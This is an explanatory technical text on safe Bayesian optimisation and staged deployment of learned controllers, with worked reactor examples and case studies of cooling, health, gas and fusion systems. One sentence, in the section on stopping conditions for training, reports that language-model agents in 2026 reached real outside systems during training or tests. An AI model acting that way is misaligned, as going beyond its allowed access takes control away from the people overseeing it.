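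One measurement cannot determine the length scale, so the engineer has to choose it. Hardware studies often fix it in advance at a short, cautious value, although Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose one for an unknown function. They cite Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), who reported safety violations caused by incorrect Gaussian process settings. The 2019 study used two standard deviations, as in the calculation above.

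### The dispute over confidence bounds

SafeOpt's proof does not use a fixed two standard deviations. It requires a multiplier large enough for the true function to stay inside the bounds at every setting and in every round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that engineers can compute:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

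The second term depends on a bound $R$ on the size of the noise, the model's noise variance $\lambda$, the accepted probability of failure $\delta$, and the kernel matrix $K_t$ of the settings tried so far. The difficulty is $B$, an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which measures how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel.

In the reactor example, a margin of 20 with a prior standard deviation of 10 means the norm is at least 2. Data can establish a lower limit like this, but not the upper limit that the proof requires, because the function could dip sharply between any two trials. Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to derive the upper limit from what engineers normally know about a system. A very high guess is safe but slows progress. With a multiplier of 10, for example, the first step from 60 °C would shrink from 4.2 °C to 1.0 °C.

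Software for SafeOpt and its variants therefore usually uses a constant multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues argue that this removes the safety guarantee. Adjusting the constant until violations stop does not solve the problem, because safe optimisation is supposed to prevent the violations that occur during the adjustment.

They tested several choices on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each function. Final performance is measured on a scale from 0 per cent at the safety threshold to 100 per cent at the function's maximum. The last column shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

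| | Multiplier of 2 | Norm limit 2.5 (too low) | Norm limit 10 (correct) | Norm limit 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

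Fiedler and colleagues emphasise the result for the worst function, where 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with a multiplier of 2. The average was about a seventh of that, but an engineer cannot know in advance whether the reactor resembles the average function or the worst one. The correct norm limit prevented violations but left nearly a third of the runs unable to start.

Violations also occurred in a separate test that used a length scale four times too long. The paper reports them in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the overall rate cannot exceed the rate on the worst function.

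LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It uses the Gaussian process to choose between safe settings but not to decide which settings are safe. If a trial at $x$ gives a measured margin $y$, the measurement error never exceeds $E$ and the margin never changes faster than $L$, then a setting $x'$ is safe when

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge 0$$

With $L = 4$ and an allowance $E$ of 1 °C, the engineer can use the batch at 60 °C to certify settings up to 64.75 °C. The length scale no longer affects safety, so the engineer can tune it freely during the search. If both limits are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic.

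The algorithm still relies on an assumption that can be wrong. With $L = 2$, it would permit 69.5 °C and overheat the reactor. The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can reason about a rate of change more easily than about a norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do for a real plant. Their results show that LoSBO works well with a correct constant, but they don't show how often engineers would choose one. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting.

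### Sampled functions and estimated baselines

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) object that the Lipschitz constant is usually unknown too. They replace both constants with a large random sample of functions. The engineer specifies how to generate plausible functions, and the algorithm adjusts each one to match the trials so far, allowing for noise. The lowest and highest values of these functions at each setting are the bounds.

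The number of functions needed depends on how many settings there are and how many quantities must be predicted. For 100 possible settings and two quantities, yield and peak temperature, the basic theorem requires about 9,000 functions to give 99 per cent confidence that the chance of the truth leaving the bounds is below 5 per cent. This guarantee applies to each round separately, so the risk may add up over a search.

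The functions may include sudden jumps, which a standard Gaussian process represents badly. An engineer who suspects that foaming begins abruptly could include functions in which the margin drops at an unknown set point. However, the proof assumes that the real function comes from the same distribution as the sampled functions. If these are all too smooth, the bounds will be too narrow, as they were with the wrong length scale.

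Sometimes nobody can measure the safety limit itself. For example, a new treatment may have to work at least as well as the standard one would have worked for the same patient, but that patient receives only one of them. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate the missing outcome from past patients who received the standard treatment. They train a predictor on some of these patients and measure its errors on the rest. They then set a safety allowance just large enough to cover the errors for all but a small, chosen fraction of patients, a technique called *conformal prediction*.

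Suppose the predictor estimates that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and 95 per cent of past patients did no more than 4 points better than predicted. The cautious estimate for the standard drug is then 14 points. If doctors accept a result up to 2 points worse than the standard one, the new drug has to lower blood pressure by at least 12 points. A drop of 11 would fail, even though the standard drug would probably have done worse.

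The algorithm also widens its confidence bounds when violations become too frequent. This keeps the violation rate within a chosen limit, but some violations can still occur. For example, a limit of 1 per cent over 200 trials allows two. Avery and colleagues report that the algorithm improved performance and stayed within the limit in tests on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings.

The errors for past patients must also be representative of the errors for new ones. If the past patients came from one hospital and the new ones come from another with older patients, the algorithm can give more weight to the older patients in the past data. This weighting does not correct for differences that are missing from the records.

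### Tests on machines and on medical data

Berkenkamp and others first applied safe Bayesian optimisation to control engineering and robotics in 2016, and quadrotors became a common test system. Stenger and colleagues cite three quadrotor studies and work on an electric drive and a legged robot. Two of the three quadrotor studies used a multiplier of 2, so their flights provide evidence about a cautious rule of thumb but do not test SafeOpt's theorem.

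Tokmak and colleagues tuned a controller for a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. In 20 trials, their algorithm found settings that performed significantly better than the initial ones, without a safety violation. With only 20 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent per trial, at 95 per cent confidence.

Particle accelerators are a harder test because they have many more settings. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) worked on two machines in Switzerland, the SwissFEL electron laser and the HIPA proton accelerator. They limited how far the settings could move between trials and reported promising results with up to 16 settings and 224 constraints. Some of the constraints apply to loss signals, which indicate that the machine is losing part of its beam.

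SafeOpt is hard to apply to the 16 settings because it checks a grid of possible values. Ten values for each setting would give $10^{16}$ combinations, and Fiedler and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about three settings. One alternative is to search along a single direction at a time. Fiedler and colleagues propose another, based on LoSBO, which uses each trial to certify that the settings in a ball around it are safe. An ordinary optimiser can then search every ball without a grid.

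Having 224 constraints raises the risk of breaking at least one, because each prediction could be wrong. Even if the model is correct, the true value falls below a lower bound of two standard deviations about 2.3 per cent of the time, so a trial whose lower bounds only just met all 224 limits would break about five of them on average. Most limits are probably far away in any one trial, but the safety margin still needs to grow with the number that are close.

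Stricker and colleagues cite a study from the chemical industry in which safe Bayesian optimisation cut constraint violations by about 80 per cent in the tuning of isotope separation. That is a large improvement, but the remaining violations would be unacceptable in a production reactor if each one might injure someone.

Sui and colleagues used recorded data to test how well SafeOpt chooses electrode positions for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. The muscle response had to stay above a threshold, because poor positions hinder recovery and are often painful. An ordinary optimiser soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

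This test was easier than treating a new patient because Sui and colleagues had already fitted the kernel to the experimental data. With a new patient, the algorithm would have to use a length scale from other patients, and its first stimulation would be given to a real person. Fiedler and colleagues also list automated deep brain stimulation among SafeOpt's applications. For any such use, doctors would need to know how many stimulations caused pain as well as how much the treatment improved.

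### Drifting systems and uneven noise

The original version of SafeOpt, like several other safe-exploration methods, never removes a setting from its safe set, so it cannot account for equipment wear. Optimisation methods for drifting systems reduce the influence of old data.

The first way is to include time in the kernel, for instance by multiplying it by $0.99^n$ for two batches $n$ days apart. In the worked step, a setting passed only if its correlation with the trial at 60 °C was at least $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. After 35 days, a new batch at 60 °C has a correlation of only 0.70 with the old trial, so even the starting point fails the test, and the plant has to repeat that batch before then. This model suits steady wear, but the engineer has to guess how fast results go out of date.

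The second way is to keep the ordinary model and discard old trials, either after a fixed time or when new results no longer match its predictions. A reset returns the search to its initial safe set, which must still be safe. Stenger and colleagues cite a study that combined this approach with safe optimisation to tune a quadcopter whose dynamics changed. Another study included time in the kernel and simulated a drive whose damping drifted steadily.

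If the plant can measure the cause of a change before the batch begins, such as warm coolant in summer, the optimiser can use that measurement as an additional input. It then computes a safe set for the day's coolant temperature, and data from last summer become useful again.

An estimated baseline can also go out of date. Avery and colleagues propose pausing the optimisation after a sudden change in the patient population and giving old data less weight during a gradual one. Their method for gradual change uses the standard treatment in every other trial to keep the baseline current, which leaves only half the trials for the search.

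Noise can also vary with the setting, contrary to the usual assumption. Hot batches, for instance, may be less repeatable than cool ones. Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm can handle this if the engineer can generate realistic examples of the noise. LoSBO can use a different allowance $E$ for each setting.

For the reactor, it matters whether the noise comes from the thermometer or from the batch itself. SafeOpt and LoSBO are designed to keep the *average* margin at a setting above zero. If the average margin is 5 °C and the peak temperature varies between batches with a standard deviation of 1 °C, overheating is extremely unlikely. If the standard deviation is 4 °C, about 11 per cent of batches would overheat, even though the setting counts as safe.

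Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the allowance $E$ to avoid false alarms, which occur when a noisy reading crosses the limit at a safe setting. If the temperature itself varies, and not just the reading, the doubled allowance also protects against overheating. Suppose a batch at 64 °C has a measured margin of 8 °C, the peak can vary by ±3 °C, and $L$ is 4. A single allowance permits the next batch to run at up to 65.25 °C, where the average margin could be zero and half of the batches might overheat. The doubled allowance limits it to 64.5 °C, which leaves room for the new batch's variation as well.

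## Testing, introducing and supervising the system

Every method described so far relies on assumptions about the reactor, and engineers can test some of these assumptions only on the running plant. They can limit the damage from a wrong assumption by introducing the system in stages and giving it more control only as evidence accumulates.

### Five stages of control

Suppose the engineer has trained a policy for the coolant valve in a simulator and added a safety filter. The table shows one way to introduce the policy. The thresholds are illustrative, and a more dangerous reaction would need stricter ones.

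| Stage | What the system does | Evidence needed to advance | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes valve positions for recorded batches | Engineers can explain every large departure from the operators' choices | A dangerous proposal sends the policy back to training |
| Recommendations without control | Proposes positions from live readings while the old controller runs the plant | 30 batches with every proposal on time and a correct response to simulated sensor faults | A late proposal or a missed fault sends the policy back to replay |
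| Operator approval | Moves the valve only when an operator accepts the proposal | 60 batches that peak below 97 °C, with a recorded reason for every rejection | If an accepted proposal takes the reactor above 97 °C, the system goes back to recommending without control |
| Limited control | Moves the valve within 10 percentage points of the old controller's choice | 300 batches without an automatic shutdown, and a higher yield than the old controller | A shutdown, a missing reading or an unexpected temperature returns the valve to the old controller |
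| Wider control | Uses the valve's full range | Continued monitoring and a yearly review | The same events return the valve to the old controller, and any change to the equipment, raw material or policy means a return to limited control |

The first two stages, replay and live recommendations, mainly test the software and the data. In replay, when the policy disagrees with the operators, the next recorded temperature still results from the operators' action, not the policy's. A policy that always opens the valve slightly too little can therefore look almost perfect in replay, then let the batch heat up steadily once it has control. Off-policy evaluation is too unreliable over 288 decisions to rule this out. Live recommendations have the same weakness, though they also reveal late readings and slow computation.

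Operator approval is the first stage in which the policy's choices affect the reactor. It works well for an optimiser that proposes one set point a day. With 288 valve decisions a day, operators may start accepting proposals out of habit, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that they judged the proposals sound. The plant could occasionally insert an obviously wrong proposal, which the software would block even if an operator accepted it, and count how often operators reject it.

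From the fourth stage on, the reactor depends more heavily on its *interlock*, an automatic device that forces the plant into a safe condition when a measurement crosses a limit. The interlock could shut the batch down at 98 °C. It should have its own thermometer and wiring, and the learned system must not be able to change its settings. It also needs a way to stop the reaction without using the coolant valve, such as injecting a chemical inhibitor, because a fast reaction can overheat even with the valve fully open.

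*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. The buildings' old rule-based controller ran by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch off the learned controller by hand, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to restart it.

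### Why a clean record proves little

Showing that overheating is rare at the plant takes far longer than detecting a gain in yield. With batch-to-batch noise of 1 percentage point in yield, alternating the old and new controllers for 126 days gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point gain.

Suppose $n$ independent batches finish without a violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

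$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At one batch a day, the bound falls very slowly:

| Batches without a violation | Time needed | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 month | 9.5% |
| 300 | 10 months | 1% |
| 3,000 | 8.2 years | 0.1% |
| 109,000 | 300 years | 0.0027% |

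The last row shows the rate that would keep the chance of any overheating in a year below 1 per cent. A single overheated batch raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by $n$, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would then take about 4,740 batches, or 13 years.

The calculation also assumes that every batch tests the same system. Over eight years, deposits build up, suppliers change and engineers update the policy, so the early batches provide little evidence about the reactor at the end. Ten identical reactors could complete 3,000 batches in ten months, but a mistake in their shared software could affect all ten at once.

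Peak temperatures contain more information than a count of violations. If 30 batches peak at 95 °C on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a normal distribution puts the chance of exceeding 100 °C at about 0.04 per cent. This estimate takes only a month, but it depends on the shape of the distribution at temperatures far above any recorded peak. A runaway reaction follows different dynamics from an ordinary warm batch, so 30 ordinary peaks provide almost no information about it.

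### What simulation, stress tests and interlocks can add

A simulator can run 100,000 batches in the time the plant takes to run a few. If none overheats, the upper bound on the overheating rate is 0.003 per cent, but only for the simulated reactor. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out some form of runaway heating, and that the policy would then overheat 2 per cent of real batches. This possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected risk, more than 30 times the simulated bound, and running more simulated batches would not reduce it.

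Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that none exist. In a *stress test*, engineers introduce a fault into the simulation, such as a stuck thermometer, weak cooling or a slow valve. If maintenance records show a stuck thermometer in one of every 500 batches, and the policy overheats 40 per cent of simulated batches with that fault, the fault contributes a 0.08 per cent risk of overheating per batch. On the plant, engineers would wait an average of 500 batches to see the fault once. But stress tests cover only faults that someone has thought of, and the 40 per cent figure is only as accurate as the simulator.

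An interlock lowers the risk because both it and the policy must fail before the reactor overheats. If 300 batches run without triggering the interlock, the upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 1 per cent. Operators can test the interlock between batches without heating the reactor, and 300 successful tests would put its failure rate below 1 per cent too. If the two fail independently, the combined bound is 0.01 per cent per batch, which the plant can show in ten months instead of 80 years. (The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90 per cent, not 95.) The chance of overheating within a year could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, so this reactor would need a more reliable interlock or a second one.

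The multiplication is invalid if one event can disable both. For example, if a power failure stopped the valve and the interlock once in 1,000 batches, that alone would make the risk ten times the combined bound. The count must also include every shutdown as a policy failure.

### Deployments with a controlled comparison

Luo and colleagues tested their learned controller, BCOOLER, on a university's chiller plant and on the cooling system of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER discarded any combination that might break a limit, using the spread among the networks' predictions as a safety margin. It usually chose the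 remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty, and explored 5 per cent of the time.

The learned and rule-based controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial building.

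This is good evidence of energy savings at the two sites, although the companies that built the system also ran the comparison. The savings might differ elsewhere. Trane had tuned the old rules before the test, so BCOOLER might save more compared with an ordinary installation. But it saved less in hot weather and at high loads, and the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings in high summer could be smaller.

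The evidence on safety is weaker. BCOOLER stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some violations occurred because people had set limits too tight for either controller to meet. The two controllers alternated days for three months, so BCOOLER was in control for only about 45 days. Even if no serious failure had occurred in those 45 days, the true rate could still be as high as 6.4 per cent of days.

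*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller uses it. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but this is a developer's statement about the method, and the energy comparison in the two buildings does not cover the data centres.

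*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a randomised trial of text messages meant to get people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more over 24 weeks. Gazi and colleagues cite it as one of several promising trials. One group received messages whose type and timing a learning algorithm chose each day by Thompson sampling. A second group received randomly chosen messages, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood.

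Daily steps rose by an estimated 19 per cent in the adaptive group, 1.6 per cent in the random group and 3.9 per cent in the control group. Random assignment makes this a stronger design than comparing people before and after they start using an app. However, the analysis covered only 168 people, against 276 in the trial plan. It left out 27 of the 195 people recruited because they had not kept the app or their step data were missing or implausible. The result therefore applies best to people who use the app consistently.

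The adaptive group also received more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group, based on the published frequencies, because the algorithm less often chose to send nothing. Part of the gain could therefore come from the extra messages rather than from better choices. The control group received hardly any messages and did slightly better than the random group, so quantity alone probably does not explain the result. A random group with the same number of messages would show whether the algorithm's choices helped. A badly chosen text message also does little harm, so the trial provides little evidence about using such an algorithm where one bad action could injure someone.

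### Deployments without a controlled comparison

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is more like the chemical reactor. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the oil company Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several reinforcement-learning agents in control of a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with amine, a solvent, and uses large amounts of steam.

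Yokogawa trained the agents in a detailed simulator and tested their responses to disturbances. It then introduced them one part of the unit at a time and left the existing interlocks in place. In preliminary results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent. Operators also report steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions.

The staged introduction is a sensible model for the reactor, but the savings are the company's own claims. Engineer Live gives neither the length of the test nor the baseline for the percentages. Gas composition and outdoor temperature both affect such a unit, so a change in either could produce part of the saving. Alternating the old and new controllers, as in the cooling tests, would help separate these effects from the new controller's. Fewer manual interventions may mean better control, or that operators are watching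 less closely.

PACMAN is a software framework for controlling fusion plasmas. A press report from September 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), described five successful experiments with it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In one of them, a reinforcement-learning model took complete control of the heating systems. But the primary paper, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025, so the experiments took place before 2026. The paper states that the model's commands were subject to fixed limits for the machine's safety.

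Only one of those five experiments used reinforcement learning. Its policy was trained in a simulator, like the learned controller on the TCV tokamak. On DIII-D, it set the power of particle beams and microwaves to follow a pressure target and create regions of the plasma that hold heat well. The other four experiments used learned models to predict or detect instabilities, or to help a conventional control method. In one, the system redirected a microwave beam when the predicted probability of an instability passed 10 per cent, and a second beam when it passed 20 per cent.

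Rothstein and colleagues show that the framework can run several kinds of model fast enough for a real plasma. The reinforcement-learning model took 0.8 milliseconds per calculation, well within its 50-millisecond control cycle. The paper does not compare the learned policy with a conventional controller, so it cannot show how much the policy improved the plasma or whether it failed less often.

| Deployment | Comparison | Main result | What remains uncertain |
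|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER, two cooling systems | Alternating days, adjusted for weather and load | 9% and 13% less energy | Savings in other seasons and buildings; rate of rare failures |
| DIAMANTE, text messages | Three randomised groups | 19% more steps, against 1.6% and 3.9% | Effect of the extra messages; results for people who stop using the app |
| Fadhili, gas treatment | None stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Baseline, test period and effect of changing conditions |
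| PACMAN, fusion plasma | None in the main paper | Five working demonstrations | Gain over conventional control; failure rate |

### Drift, failed sensors and operator overrides

A system that passes every stage can still become unsafe later. Luo and colleagues saw the performance of chillers fall over months or years as scale and dirt built up, then jump when someone cleaned them. The chillers' temperature sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F.

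That correction saved energy, but it would be wrong as soon as a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, and the water would be at 47 °F until the model adapted. Repairs can therefore be as risky as wear, so the reactor should return to limited control after maintenance as well as after a fault.

The plant can detect slow drift by comparing predicted and measured peak temperatures. If the prediction error normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and deposits suddenly raise every peak by 0.5 °C, the average error over 16 batches will be about two standard errors above zero. Detecting such a change with reasonable confidence takes more than two weeks, and the plant's safety margin must cover the drift until then. Using the five-minute readings would speed up detection, though successive readings are not independent.

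Sensor failures need a faster response. In the cooling tests, Luo and colleagues found missing values, frozen readings, sudden jumps and measurements in the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but engineers discovered others only by watching the system closely or after control had switched back to the old rules.

PACMAN checks for errors such as impossible temperatures and measurements that are too old. If a controller lacks a valid input, it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and tells the operators. Rothstein and colleagues warn that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence as a future default. The same problem applies to the reactor, where leaving the valve 20 per cent open while the reaction speeds up may be the worst possible response. When readings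 fail, the backup policy should open the valve fully, and the interlock should stop the batch if that isn't enough.

In DIAMANTE, the most common data failure occurred when a participant's phone stopped sending step counts. The system then texted the participant every day, and a researcher telephoned if the gap lasted more than three days. Participants were still missing an average of 20 days of step data.

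Operators' overrides also make it harder to measure how safe the policy is. Suppose operators take over during 20 of 300 batches and none overheats. The 1 per cent bound applies to the policy together with its operators, because nobody knows how many of the 20 would have overheated without them. If all 20 would have overheated, the policy's own rate is nearly 7 per cent. Before it reduces supervision, the plant should record the reason for each override and run the interrupted batches in a simulator. The training data must also show which valve positions the policy did not choose, as with a safety filter's corrections.

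Training itself needs conditions for stopping. In 2026, language-model agents in training or tests reached real outside systems, and developers paused some reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused training (*Path to Astra*, September 2026), and Anthropic reported pausing training in higher-risk environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

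### Retraining and the record of earlier tests

Retraining can correct for drift, but it also replaces the policy that produced the safety record. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so its record is evidence more about the retraining procedure and its safeguards than about any single version. Rothstein told gHale that installing PACMAN's first model took months and the second only a couple of days, which makes weekly replacement possible. A reactor policy replaced every week would complete at most seven batches.

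Clinical trials usually avoid this problem by fixing the learning algorithm in advance. Gazi and colleagues explain that the algorithm may update its policy during a trial, but that changing the algorithm itself can invalidate the results. Researchers therefore redesign it between trials. In its first trial, HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks, decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a fixed 60 per cent probability of sending one. Its developers used those data to design and simulate a learning algorithm for the second trial. That algorithm kept the probabilities of sending and not sending above zero so that researchers could compare the two choices afterwards.

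A new version also needs tests beyond its average prediction error. Luo and colleagues found that early models ignored the controller's actions. The old rules had hardly varied some settings, so a model could predict the records well without learning what those settings did. The team therefore changed one setting at a time in the model and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then relied mainly on the combined score from these tests to decide whether to release a new version. For the reactor, a similar test would be to close the valve by 10 percentage points in the model and check that the predicted temperature rises by about 1 °C.

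Such tests can catch a bad update, but they do not prevent one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, limit the update in advance, so that every policy the training can produce keeps an earlier safety property. Their method has three steps:

1. List every state in which at least one action is unsafe, with the safe actions for each.
2. Find a box around the old policy's parameters within which every policy prefers a safe action in all those states.
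3. Retrain on the new task, and move any parameter that leaves the box back to its edge.

The second step uses the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. If a state has at most $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(1+M)$, the most probable action is certain to be safe. For example, if the safe valve positions at 97 °C are 60, 80 and 100 per cent, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the probabilities of these three positions total 76 per cent, at least one of them has more than 25 per cent, while no unsafe position can have more than 24 per cent. The plant must always use the most probable position, because choosing at random according to the policy's probabilities could still select an unsafe one.

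An algorithm calculates the lowest total that any parameters in the box could give, and makes the box as large as it can while keeping that total above the threshold. If $\theta_0$ are the old parameters, $\alpha$ the distances from the centre of the box to its sides, and $g$ the direction of the training update with step size $\eta$, then each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\theta + \eta g,\ \theta_0-\alpha,\ \theta_0+\alpha\big)$$

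For example, if a parameter started at 0.80 and may change by 0.05, an update that would raise it to 0.92 stops at 0.85.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In one, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained on a lake with the holes in different places. With every retraining method, the agent learned to cross the new lake. On the original lake, it stayed safe in every run after retraining with SafeAdapt, compared with 10 per cent of runs after ordinary retraining and 60 per cent after a common method that only discourages large parameter changes. On a larger lake, SafeAdapt still preserved safety but did slightly worse on the new task. The proof does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs well on the new task.

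The method needs a complete, finite list of states, which is hard to produce for a reactor with many sensors. More importantly, it preserves safety only under the old list of unsafe actions. If a 60 per cent valve position was safe at 97 °C with clean cooling surfaces but is unsafe once deposits form, the updated policy can remain certified and still overheat the reactor. Whenever the equipment changes, the engineer has to revise the list, certify a policy against it, and restart the count of clean batches under limited control.
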